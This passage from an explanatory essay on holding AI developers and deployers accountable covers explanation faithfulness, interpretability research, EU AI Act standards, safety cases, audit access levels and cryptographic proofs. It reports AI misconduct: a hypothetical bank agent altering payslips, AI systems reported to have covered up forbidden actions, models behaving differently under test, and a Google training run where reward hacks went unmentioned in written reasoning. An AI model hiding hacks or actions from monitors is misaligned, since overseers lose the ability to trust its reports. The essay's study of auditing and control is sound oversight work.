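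An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model works. Suppose the model relies on postcode, which in this city correlates with both race and income. The regulator reads the rule about income, asks a few questions about the threshold, finds it reasonable and closes the file. The bank has informed the regulator, and the regulator has questioned and judged the bank, but the breach continues. A refusal to explain would have done less damage because it would have aroused suspicion. The false explanation lowers the detection rate in the deterrence condition, while everyone believes the rate has gone up.

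Busuioc and colleagues think this danger is systematic, because a system's provider usually controls the explanation and has a stake in what it reveals. They compare AI providers with the European Central Bank, which answered demands for openness by arguing that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it, and resisted giving access to the raw material. They want providers to disclose the underlying system as well as explain it, so that outsiders can check the explanation.

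Explaining the agent is harder. The method of Doshi-Velez and colleagues works best when investigators know in advance which terms they will ask about, but an agent's inputs may run to thousands of words of email and web pages. The agent will readily give fluent reasons, but they may not describe what led it to act. An investigator could instead repeat the task many times with and without a suspicious email from the customer. If the agent altered the payslip in 30 of 100 runs with the email and in 2 of 100 without it, the email probably mattered. This test is possible only if someone kept the emails, instructions, tool results and model version.

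Some questions about a system can be answered without explaining its individual decisions. Approval rates may show that the loan model favours men over equally qualified women, and certain kinds of discrimination are visible only in aggregate figures like these. But as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, statistics cannot be used to assign blame for a particular decision, so they cannot settle the suspicion about the payslip, which concerns a single event.

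### How far researchers can see inside a model

Another way to check an explanation is to examine the computation itself, as mechanistic interpretability aims to do. A neural network contains many simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Researchers long believed that most neurons responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that became active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same ones, so researchers trained a second model to separate those concepts.

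*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and about 7% more had two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

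*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to a model's output. The study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. It also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

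Clear neurons do not make a model easy to follow, because the model uses so many of them at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share matters at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. If the agent were that large and processed 10,000 tokens on one loan application, an investigator would have to account for almost three billion neuron activations. Software could summarise them, but someone would have to check the summary.

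Specialists disagree about how much has changed. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did not think the essay significantly changed the big picture. Both were responding to the essay in October, before the November studies supplied more evidence. testingthewaters found Goodfire's work convincing in many respects, but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

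Even if a regulator knew what every neuron represented, it could not tell from that what the agent did. A neuron that represents forgery might be active both when the agent refuses to alter a payslip and when it alters one. The difference lies in the way many neurons combine, and Cammarata acknowledges that how much these combinations matter is an open question. The regulator also has to judge the bank, and no neuron records what the bank's managers knew or which warnings they ignored.

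Evidence about components is more useful when a company has made a claim about the inside of its model. Some developers use "unlearning" methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. An examiner who saw only the model's answers could easily have believed the knowledge was gone. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, although neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

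Two leading research teams have narrowed their goals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that its team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A regulator would want to know the same about the payslip, but for now the best tools for finding out belong largely to the companies under investigation.

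### People and companies are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to a standard no human meets. Loan officers act on hunches, and one researcher quoted in the paper thinks a well-groomed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. People also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards and sincerely believe them. Yet a UK House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can generate a full explanation of its decisions, even if this means delay. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think it should resemble the reasons people give one another. A stricter requirement could keep accurate tools out of use and leave decisions to people whose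 reasoning is no easier to examine.

This objection is strong for the loan model. No investigator can put the same applicant before the same loan officer twice with only race changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say AI systems have the advantage of making decisions that are reproducible and free from social pressure. A regulator with proper access may well find it easier to prove discrimination by the model than by the officer it replaced.

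The agent is a harder case because courts rely on a witness who remembers the event and has something to lose by lying, and on colleagues who may contradict the witness, rather than on seeing into people's heads. When investigators question the agent months later, the answers may come from a new version that has no record of the payslip and does not face prison for lying. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, specifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

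But the bank, not the agent, has to explain and justify what happened. Companies have always been opaque too, since no outsider can tell what thousands of employees know, yet courts judge them from emails, minutes and sworn testimony. Employees produce much of this evidence by working together. Software that does the same work may leave no comparable evidence unless someone designs it to, and the evidence that exists may be split between the bank, the developer and other suppliers.

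### What a law could change and what needs research

Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people usually remember enough to explain a decision later, whereas AI systems do not automatically store the information an explanation would need. Designers can make them record their inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly. A statute could require these records, the preservation of old versions, and access for regulators, and none of this would need a scientific advance. Recruiting skilled staff would take longer, but it also needs only money and time.

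When evidence is missing, courts can also draw an inference against the party that should have supplied it, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. If the bank had no log of the agent's edits, a court might presume that the agent altered the payslip, which would give other banks a reason to keep logs. These rules have to be in place before the event because a court can't recover a log that nobody kept.

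Subpoenas do not help when the company does not know the answer either. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether an agent's stated reasons match its computation, or whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to untested situations. These questions require research, and setting a legal deadline does not guarantee an answer.

Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for some rules than for others. To enforce a ban on submitting altered documents, a regulator needs to know what the agent changed, who gave it access and what the bank did after the first complaint, and good records can show all of this. To enforce a ban on releasing models that are disposed to deceive, the regulator would have to judge the disposition itself. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex raised both kinds of question. OpenAI's records could show which safeguards were running, but not whether the model had long-range autonomy.

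## Standards and safety cases as the measure of conduct

A regulator cannot judge a company without a standard, even if it obtains every log, test result and email it asks for. Lechterman argues that accountability can check conduct against norms but cannot supply them. After a disaster at a chemical plant, the victims can call the company to account because negligence law and pollution limits already exist. With AI, people disagree about what the norms should be. Lechterman imagines a credit-rating algorithm designed to widen access to loans. It widens access and reduces defaults, but treats certain people unfairly. Whether the algorithm is acceptable depends on whether those holding its designers to account judge intentions, actions or results.

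Having too many standards is also a problem, because a company can choose to account for itself under whichever set burdens it least. Lechterman cites a 2019 count of 84 initiatives to set out ethical principles for AI.

Courts seem to be a partial counterexample to Lechterman's limit, because they sometimes create a standard while judging a case. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing the weather warnings, since neither had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. The judges derived the rule about radios from an older duty to provide a seaworthy vessel, and they did so four years after the barges sank. The limit therefore seems right about general norms but too strict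 about their details, which a forum can work out if somebody brings it cases. If the first case is a catastrophe, however, the forum works out those details only after the harm is done.

Lechterman also qualifies the claim, arguing that written accounts help people discover problems and refine their standards, and that people can condemn an obvious violation of human rights without a complete theory of justice.

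### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems and many medical devices, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", a general norm that leaves much undecided. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) examines this phrase using the example of an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma".

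Three imaginary programs each examine the same 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma. The blank program flags no one, the selective program flags 52 people, and the cautious program flags 318.

| | Blank | Selective | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 | 40 | 300 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
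| F1 score: combines the share of melanomas found with the share of flags that are right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the shares right among the sick and among the healthy | 50% | 80% | 93% |

Each of the three measures ranks a different program first. To choose between the selective program and the cautious one, someone has to decide how many false alarms one more detected melanoma is worth. The cautious program finds six more melanomas and raises 260 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a melanoma is at least 43 times as bad as alarming a healthy person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that anyone who sets such a number assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

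Even a regulator who had settled on a number would struggle to relate it to a score. Developers can adjust the F-score with a weight, β, that makes finding cases count for more. The cautious program scores higher than the selective one once β passes about 4.9, which has no obvious connection to 43.

Developers also make choices about the test data. They may balance a test set by sex and by ethnicity but not by the two combined, and so fail to notice that the program does badly for Black women. It also matters whether they split one patient's photographs between the training and test sets.

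Then someone has to decide what score is good enough. A program that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists, though it is unclear whether it should outperform the average dermatologist or the best. A program that only supplements visits to a family doctor could be acceptable with a lower score. If a program does something nobody did before, there is no human score to compare it with.

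A benchmark score cannot settle whether accuracy is appropriate, because the score already depends on these choices. The act does require providers to list and justify their metrics and to report accuracy for relevant groups of people. A forum can question what providers report, but the act does not specify which justifications it should reject.

### Europe's late standards

EU product law normally leaves such details to technical standards. The legislation states a general requirement, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write a standard that explains how to meet it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the standard against the act and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a "harmonised" standard is presumed to have complied, but it may instead prove its compliance in some other way.

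The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, according to a Council of the EU document. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut, under which the bodies skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation goes well and leave any comments for the next version.

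European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on October 21, 2026, counted one harmonised standard, with the rest still in development. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Estonian standards body EVS links it especially to Article 17 of the act, whereas the accuracy duty is in Article 15. A company that follows the standard can therefore be presumed to comply with the act's requirements on quality management, but not with those on accuracy. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as drafts, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the one on cybersecurity.

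Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the finished accuracy standard to explain how to select, measure and document metrics. It probably won't specify which melanoma program to prefer. European standard-setters usually avoid hard moral questions, so they would leave those to the companies and ultimately to enforcement agencies.

The missing standards were one reason the law was delayed. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the act's general start date. Duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on August 2, 2028.

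The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament both rejected this. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Fixed dates stop a slow standards committee from postponing the law again, but they also mean that a bank may have to show that its loan model is appropriately accurate before anyone has published a method for doing so.

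The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

Because these standards carry legal weight, it matters who writes them. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC, and how diverse the experts on the drafting committee are. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the question was still open on November 27, 2026.

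### What experts could check

A clear standard is of little use if nobody knows how to check it. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines which technical items experts could verify in two checklists for governments that buy AI: Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, which was piloted in the UK and Brazil. The paper assumes there are enough qualified experts, so the gaps it identifies come from missing methods and unmade decisions. Understaffing at agencies would add to those gaps.

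| Subject | Experts could already | New methods needed to | People still had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Find outliers and imbalances between known groups | Predict how flaws in the data affect results | What counts as fair data and proper consent |
| Monitoring | Track a chosen measure and flag unusual values | Track many measures without a flood of false alarms | What to monitor and how much change is safe |
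| Explaining a model | Build simple, readable models for tables of data | Make large models readable | What to disclose, and to whom |
| Explaining a decision | Find the nearest case with a different outcome | Define "nearest" for images and text | What makes an explanation "meaningful" |
| Objectives | Map trade-offs between stated goals | Measure whether a technical objective matches a policy goal | What the policy goal is |
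| Privacy | Give mathematical guarantees for some uses | Protect privacy in generative models | How strict the guarantee must be |
| Human involvement | Send uncertain cases to a person | Stop people from relying on the system too much | Which people to involve, and when |

Some of the decisions in the last column only look technical. Canada requires a "meaningful explanation" when a system denies someone a benefit, and experts can often calculate the smallest change to an application that would reverse the result. But Shen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary COVID test may help someone who thinks their voice-based test result is wrong more than an explanation of vocal features would. They also describe healthcare algorithms that predicted patients' costs without bias, so an inspector who examined only the predictions would have passed them. But using those costs to measure illness could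 still disadvantage minority groups, who spend less because they have poorer access to care.

This review covered known methods, and nobody applied the lists to a real product. A method that works in research papers may fail on a particular system, so the review is better evidence of what experts could not do in 2023 than of what they could.

Progress since then has been uneven. Researchers can interpret individual neurons much better than in 2023, but some newer models' written reasoning is harder to monitor. Shen and colleagues drew many of their examples from self-driving cars and loan decisions, but a monitor has much more to watch when an agent operates other software.

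There has been less progress on the decisions left to people. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a shorter journal version of the study, repeats that many of these decisions inherently need more than technical expertise. In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that clarified what "appropriate" accuracy means.

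### Three ways to set the measure

Suppose a regulator wants to stop the bank's agent from passing altered payslips to loan officers. It could write a detailed rule that agents may read customers' documents but not edit them. An inspector can check compliance quickly, and the rule treats every bank alike. But the regulator has to foresee each danger, and a bank that follows the rule has complied even if its agent finds another way to mislead a loan officer.

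Alternatively, the regulator could let the bank write its own standard and hold the bank to it, as California does with frontier developers' safety frameworks. The bank knows its software better than any official and can update the standard quickly, but it also has a motive to promise little and word its promises vaguely.

A third option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator sets the goal, the bank argues that its system meets it, and the regulator can reject the argument. Britain introduced this approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

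Under a safety case, missing evidence counts against the company, whereas under a rule or a company framework it helps the company, because the regulator has to prove a breach. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a regulator reviewing a safety case could have told OpenAI to keep the extra safeguards until it had a definitive way to measure the model's autonomy. Reviewing a safety case takes more expertise than checking a setting, which almost anyone can do, because the regulator's staff must be able to find the weak point in an expert's argument.

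### A small safety case

A safety case for the bank's agent, with invented figures, might run as follows:

1. Claim: at most one application in 100,000 will reach a loan officer with a document that the agent has altered.
2. Argument: the agent can read stored documents but not edit them, and a separate program compares each document with a digital fingerprint taken when the customer uploaded it. An altered document gets through only if both barriers fail. If each fails once in 1,000 applications, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million.
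3. Evidence: the bank supplies its access settings, and its testers tried 3,000 times to get past each barrier without success. This supports a failure rate of no more than about one in 1,000 for each.
4. Rebuttal: a reviewer notices that one administrator account controls both barriers. If one in 50 failures of the first barrier comes from a mistake with that account that also disables the second, both fail about once in 50,000 applications, which is twice the claimed rate.

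The bank must now either give the barriers separate administrators and submit new evidence, or ask the regulator to accept a weaker claim. If it can do neither, the agent stays switched off. The reviewer found the flaw without knowing anything about the agent's neurons or intentions, because the argument is based on the worst case, in which the agent tries to alter a document every time.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), call this a control argument and describe three other kinds for advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. The second depends on good behaviour in tests continuing afterwards, which nobody can yet establish reliably.

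OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Some of the measures the document describes could serve as evidence in a control argument. For example, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test that containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures are specific enough for a reviewer to challenge. However, if the reviewers all work for OpenAI, the company still answers only to itself. A safety case will make it accountable only when someone outside the company can question the argument and reject it.

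### Confirmation bias and unquantified confidence

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Britain had already seen an example in 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

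Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes a search for rebuttals, preferably by people whose job is to defeat the argument. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would start from the dangers. The defenders' reply seems reasonable if the critics are independent and have enough time. But searching for rebuttals doesn't help with dangers that nobody thinks of, which are probably more common in a new technology than in an aircraft that engineers have known for decades.

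A second criticism is that a safety case gives no reliable figure for how confident a reader should be. Suppose an argument depends on ten steps, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the conclusion has about a 60% chance of being right. That rises to 95% if the steps would all fail together, and falls to 50% if no two could. Reviewers can't tell which of these applies from their judgements about single steps. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating such confidence and showed that they can produce implausible results.

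One reply is that passing a benchmark or obeying a detailed rule still leaves uncertain how likely a system is to cause harm, without showing where the uncertainty lies. Experience after approval can also be used to correct a safety case. If the bank found two altered payslips in its first 20,000 applications, the regulator would have good reason to reopen a case in which the bank had promised one in 100,000.

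The regulator still has to decide whether one in 100,000 is good enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that no industrial activity should expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets a comparable limit, so a developer writing a safety case today has to choose its own.

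## Access, testing and proof for an outside examiner

Suppose the regulator accepts the bank's limit of one altered document in 100,000 applications. An outside examiner then has to check whether the agent stays within that limit. Unless a law sets the terms of access, the bank and the agent's developer decide how much the examiner can see.

### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, an examiner can send inputs to a system and see only its outputs. This is enough to prove that a fault exists. If the agent alters a payslip during a test, the examiner can confirm it without looking inside the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access because it gives them concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Black-box tests also work on systems of any design and avoid some of the risks of deeper access.

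Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe what such an examiner can miss. Nobody can try every input, so the examiner has to guess which ones matter and can easily overlook failures that only unusual inputs trigger. The examiner also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. If the agent refuses to forge a document, the refusal may come from a filter that the bank could switch off. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

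White-box access lets an examiner inspect the model's internal parameters and computations. The examiner can then calculate which changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a bad output, instead of searching by trial and error. Some of the inputs found this way look like gibberish, and no human tester would think to type them. An examiner can also test a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous ability by training the model a little further on a few harmful examples and seeing whether the ability returns.

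White-box access can also supply evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give an example about political bias that carries over to the loan model. An examiner could train a second program to guess applicants' race from the loan model's internal activity. If the program did no better than chance, the loan model would probably not be using race. Black-box tests could only add cases in which race seemed to make no difference.

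The paper surveys techniques but does not measure how many more faults a white-box audit would catch, so the increase in the detection rate is uncertain. It also reports that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Researchers have also broken into closed models with attacks they developed on open ones.

An examiner needs documents and interviews to find out what the company knew, because neither kind of access shows it. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It covers training data, code, development methods, details of how a company uses the system, and the results of its internal tests. If a report from before the launch recorded the agent editing a payslip, a court would learn more about the bank's conduct from it than from thousands of new tests. Documents also help examiners decide what to test. If the bank's own testers used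 only typed payslips, an outside examiner could start with photographs of handwritten ones.

Documents are of little use without people to explain them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

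Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built an assessment largely around interviews. It has questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and a rubric for grading the system and the process behind it. They tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they assume that a good process leads to a good system without trying to show that it does.

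### What 3,000 clean tests establish

The bank's safety case took 3,000 clean tests of each barrier as evidence of a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000. To see where that figure comes from, let q be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

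(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.001

Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot exclude a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce a million failures over a billion uses.

An examiner would need about 300,000 clean tests to check the whole agent against the limit of one in 100,000. If the agent altered one document in 50,000, twice the permitted rate, an examiner who ran only 3,000 tests would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one altered document. This 6% is the detection rate, d, in the deterrence condition, and it is very low even though the examiner has made no mistake.

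The bank's safety case needed far fewer tests because it multiplied the failure rates of two barriers, but that calculation isn't valid if the barriers share a weakness.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of customers send payslips in a foreign currency, the agent alters half of these, and the testers didn't think to include any. All 3,000 tests find no alterations, yet the agent alters one payslip in 200, five times the supposed upper bound. The assumption is weakest when customers try to make the system fail, because a fraudster looks for an input that makes it fail and uses it repeatedly. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it.

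Checking a random sample of real applications solves the problem of unrepresentative tests, but it can only be done after the agent has started work. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that sampling real interactions does not help anticipate problems. The regulator would probably want tests before launch and samples afterwards.

### Right once and right every time

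A high average score can also hide unreliable behaviour. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. This figure averaged only 85.8% for the same five models.

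The score that matters depends on how the agent is used. A customer who asks it to explain a form can ask again if the answer makes no sense, but a bank that lets it process payslips without human checks needs it to be right every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which should concern a bank whose customers photograph their payslips.

The two scores also show that mistakes cluster. If every try were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because a model tends to get some questions right on every try and others wrong repeatedly. Repeating a test therefore adds less information than running a new one. Suppose the bank's 3,000 tests were 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and each scenario always passed or always failed. The bank would have only 30 independent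 results, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in ten.

A bank cannot use the benchmark to estimate how often its agent will fail in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the set is harder for models than a typical run of simple requests. People also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original versions of the questions right with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad.

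### Written reasoning as a record

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal a problem that doesn't show in its final answer. If the model writes "the customer's income is too low, so I'll change the figure", the examiner doesn't need statistics to detect the problem. But the developer can make this record unreliable, even unintentionally.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of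 hacks with no mention of the shortcut rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

An examiner who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a great improvement while the model's behavior was getting worse. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests the pressure caused the change. Google studied only a small run, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

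An examiner cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether training has had this effect. The developer's training records would help, which is another reason to ask for documents. A regulator could create the same problem by fining companies whenever a model's reasoning mentioned a forbidden act, because they could avoid fines by training their models not to mention such acts. Rewarding companies that report what they find and penalising those that train on the reasoning would give them a better incentive.

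### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know which of these methods the auditors used and which claims they accepted without checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit supports and how far it relies on the company's word.

| Level | Access | What the auditors take on trust | Rough cost |
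|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of black-box access, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
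| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware, by several separate teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

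The levels matter in disputes like those over OpenAI's models. An AAL-1 auditor could have asked whether OpenAI had privately assigned the missing risk tiers to GPT-5.6, but would largely have had to trust the answer. An AAL-2 auditor could have compared logs and release records with the company's account of which safeguards were running when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. No assurance level would have settled what the disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework meant.

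A high level means the auditors are confident in their conclusion, even if they concluded that the safeguards are poor. A customer could easily mistake "AAL-3" for a safety rating, so a company should not be able to advertise the level without also stating the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they reported that auditors had run early pilots at AAL-1, and they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. These are loose estimates, and many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems.

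One obstacle to the top two levels is that auditors have to know that nobody has withheld anything important, and small acts can have large consequences. An employee might carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or an engineer might switch off a safeguard for an afternoon. One remedy is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that a secret training run would show up as a gap in the records. This is technically difficult, and even complete records would soon be out of date without continuous monitoring.

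The other obstacle is that a company often can't prove its honesty without revealing the information it most needs to protect. Arms inspectors have the same problem, because a country can show that it is keeping a treaty only by letting rivals look at its weapons. Several governments have had to develop special technology to get around this problem.

The largest developers can more easily afford audits. But an AAL-2 audit costs at least as much as California's maximum penalty for a violation, so the penalty alone gives a company little reason to buy an audit.

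### Proving a decision without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check some claims without seeing the secret information behind them. Suppose the bank wants to prove that it judged every applicant with the same loan model, but does not want to publish the model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before using the model, the bank runs the file through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, called a commitment. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank has no practical way of finding a different model that would fit it.
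2. The bank publishes the commitment somewhere that fixes the date, such as an official journal.
3. For each application, the bank also publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and another to the decision.
4. The bank then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed model, given the committed data, produces the committed decision.
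5. The applicant, or anyone else, checks the proof with a computer program.
6. If the applicant later sues, the court can order the bank to hand over the model and the digital key that opens the commitment. If the bank has swapped the model, the two will not match.

An applicant who checks the proof knows that the bank chose the model before the application arrived and used it for every other decision that carries the same commitment. The bank could also prove certain facts about the model, for instance that a particular decision would have been the same if the applicant had given a different gender.

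Proofs like these are already practical for simple records. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for court-approved surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions are consistent without exposing an investigation. The paper found that the cryptography ran efficiently. Proofs about a small loan model should also be manageable, because the model does relatively little arithmetic.

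Proving a run of a large language model takes much more computation. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 proofs a day would keep about 100 machines busy, and an agent may run its model many times for one application. Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the cost of the most compact proofs "prohibitively high". Brundage and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that practical use at scale needed more research.

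Spot checks would require less computing, because committing to a decision takes far less than proving it. The bank could commit to all 10,000 decisions each day and let the regulator choose 100 for it to prove, which would take about 25 machine-hours. If the bank had used a different model for 1% of its decisions, this sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The bank could not change the record after learning which decisions the regulator had picked.

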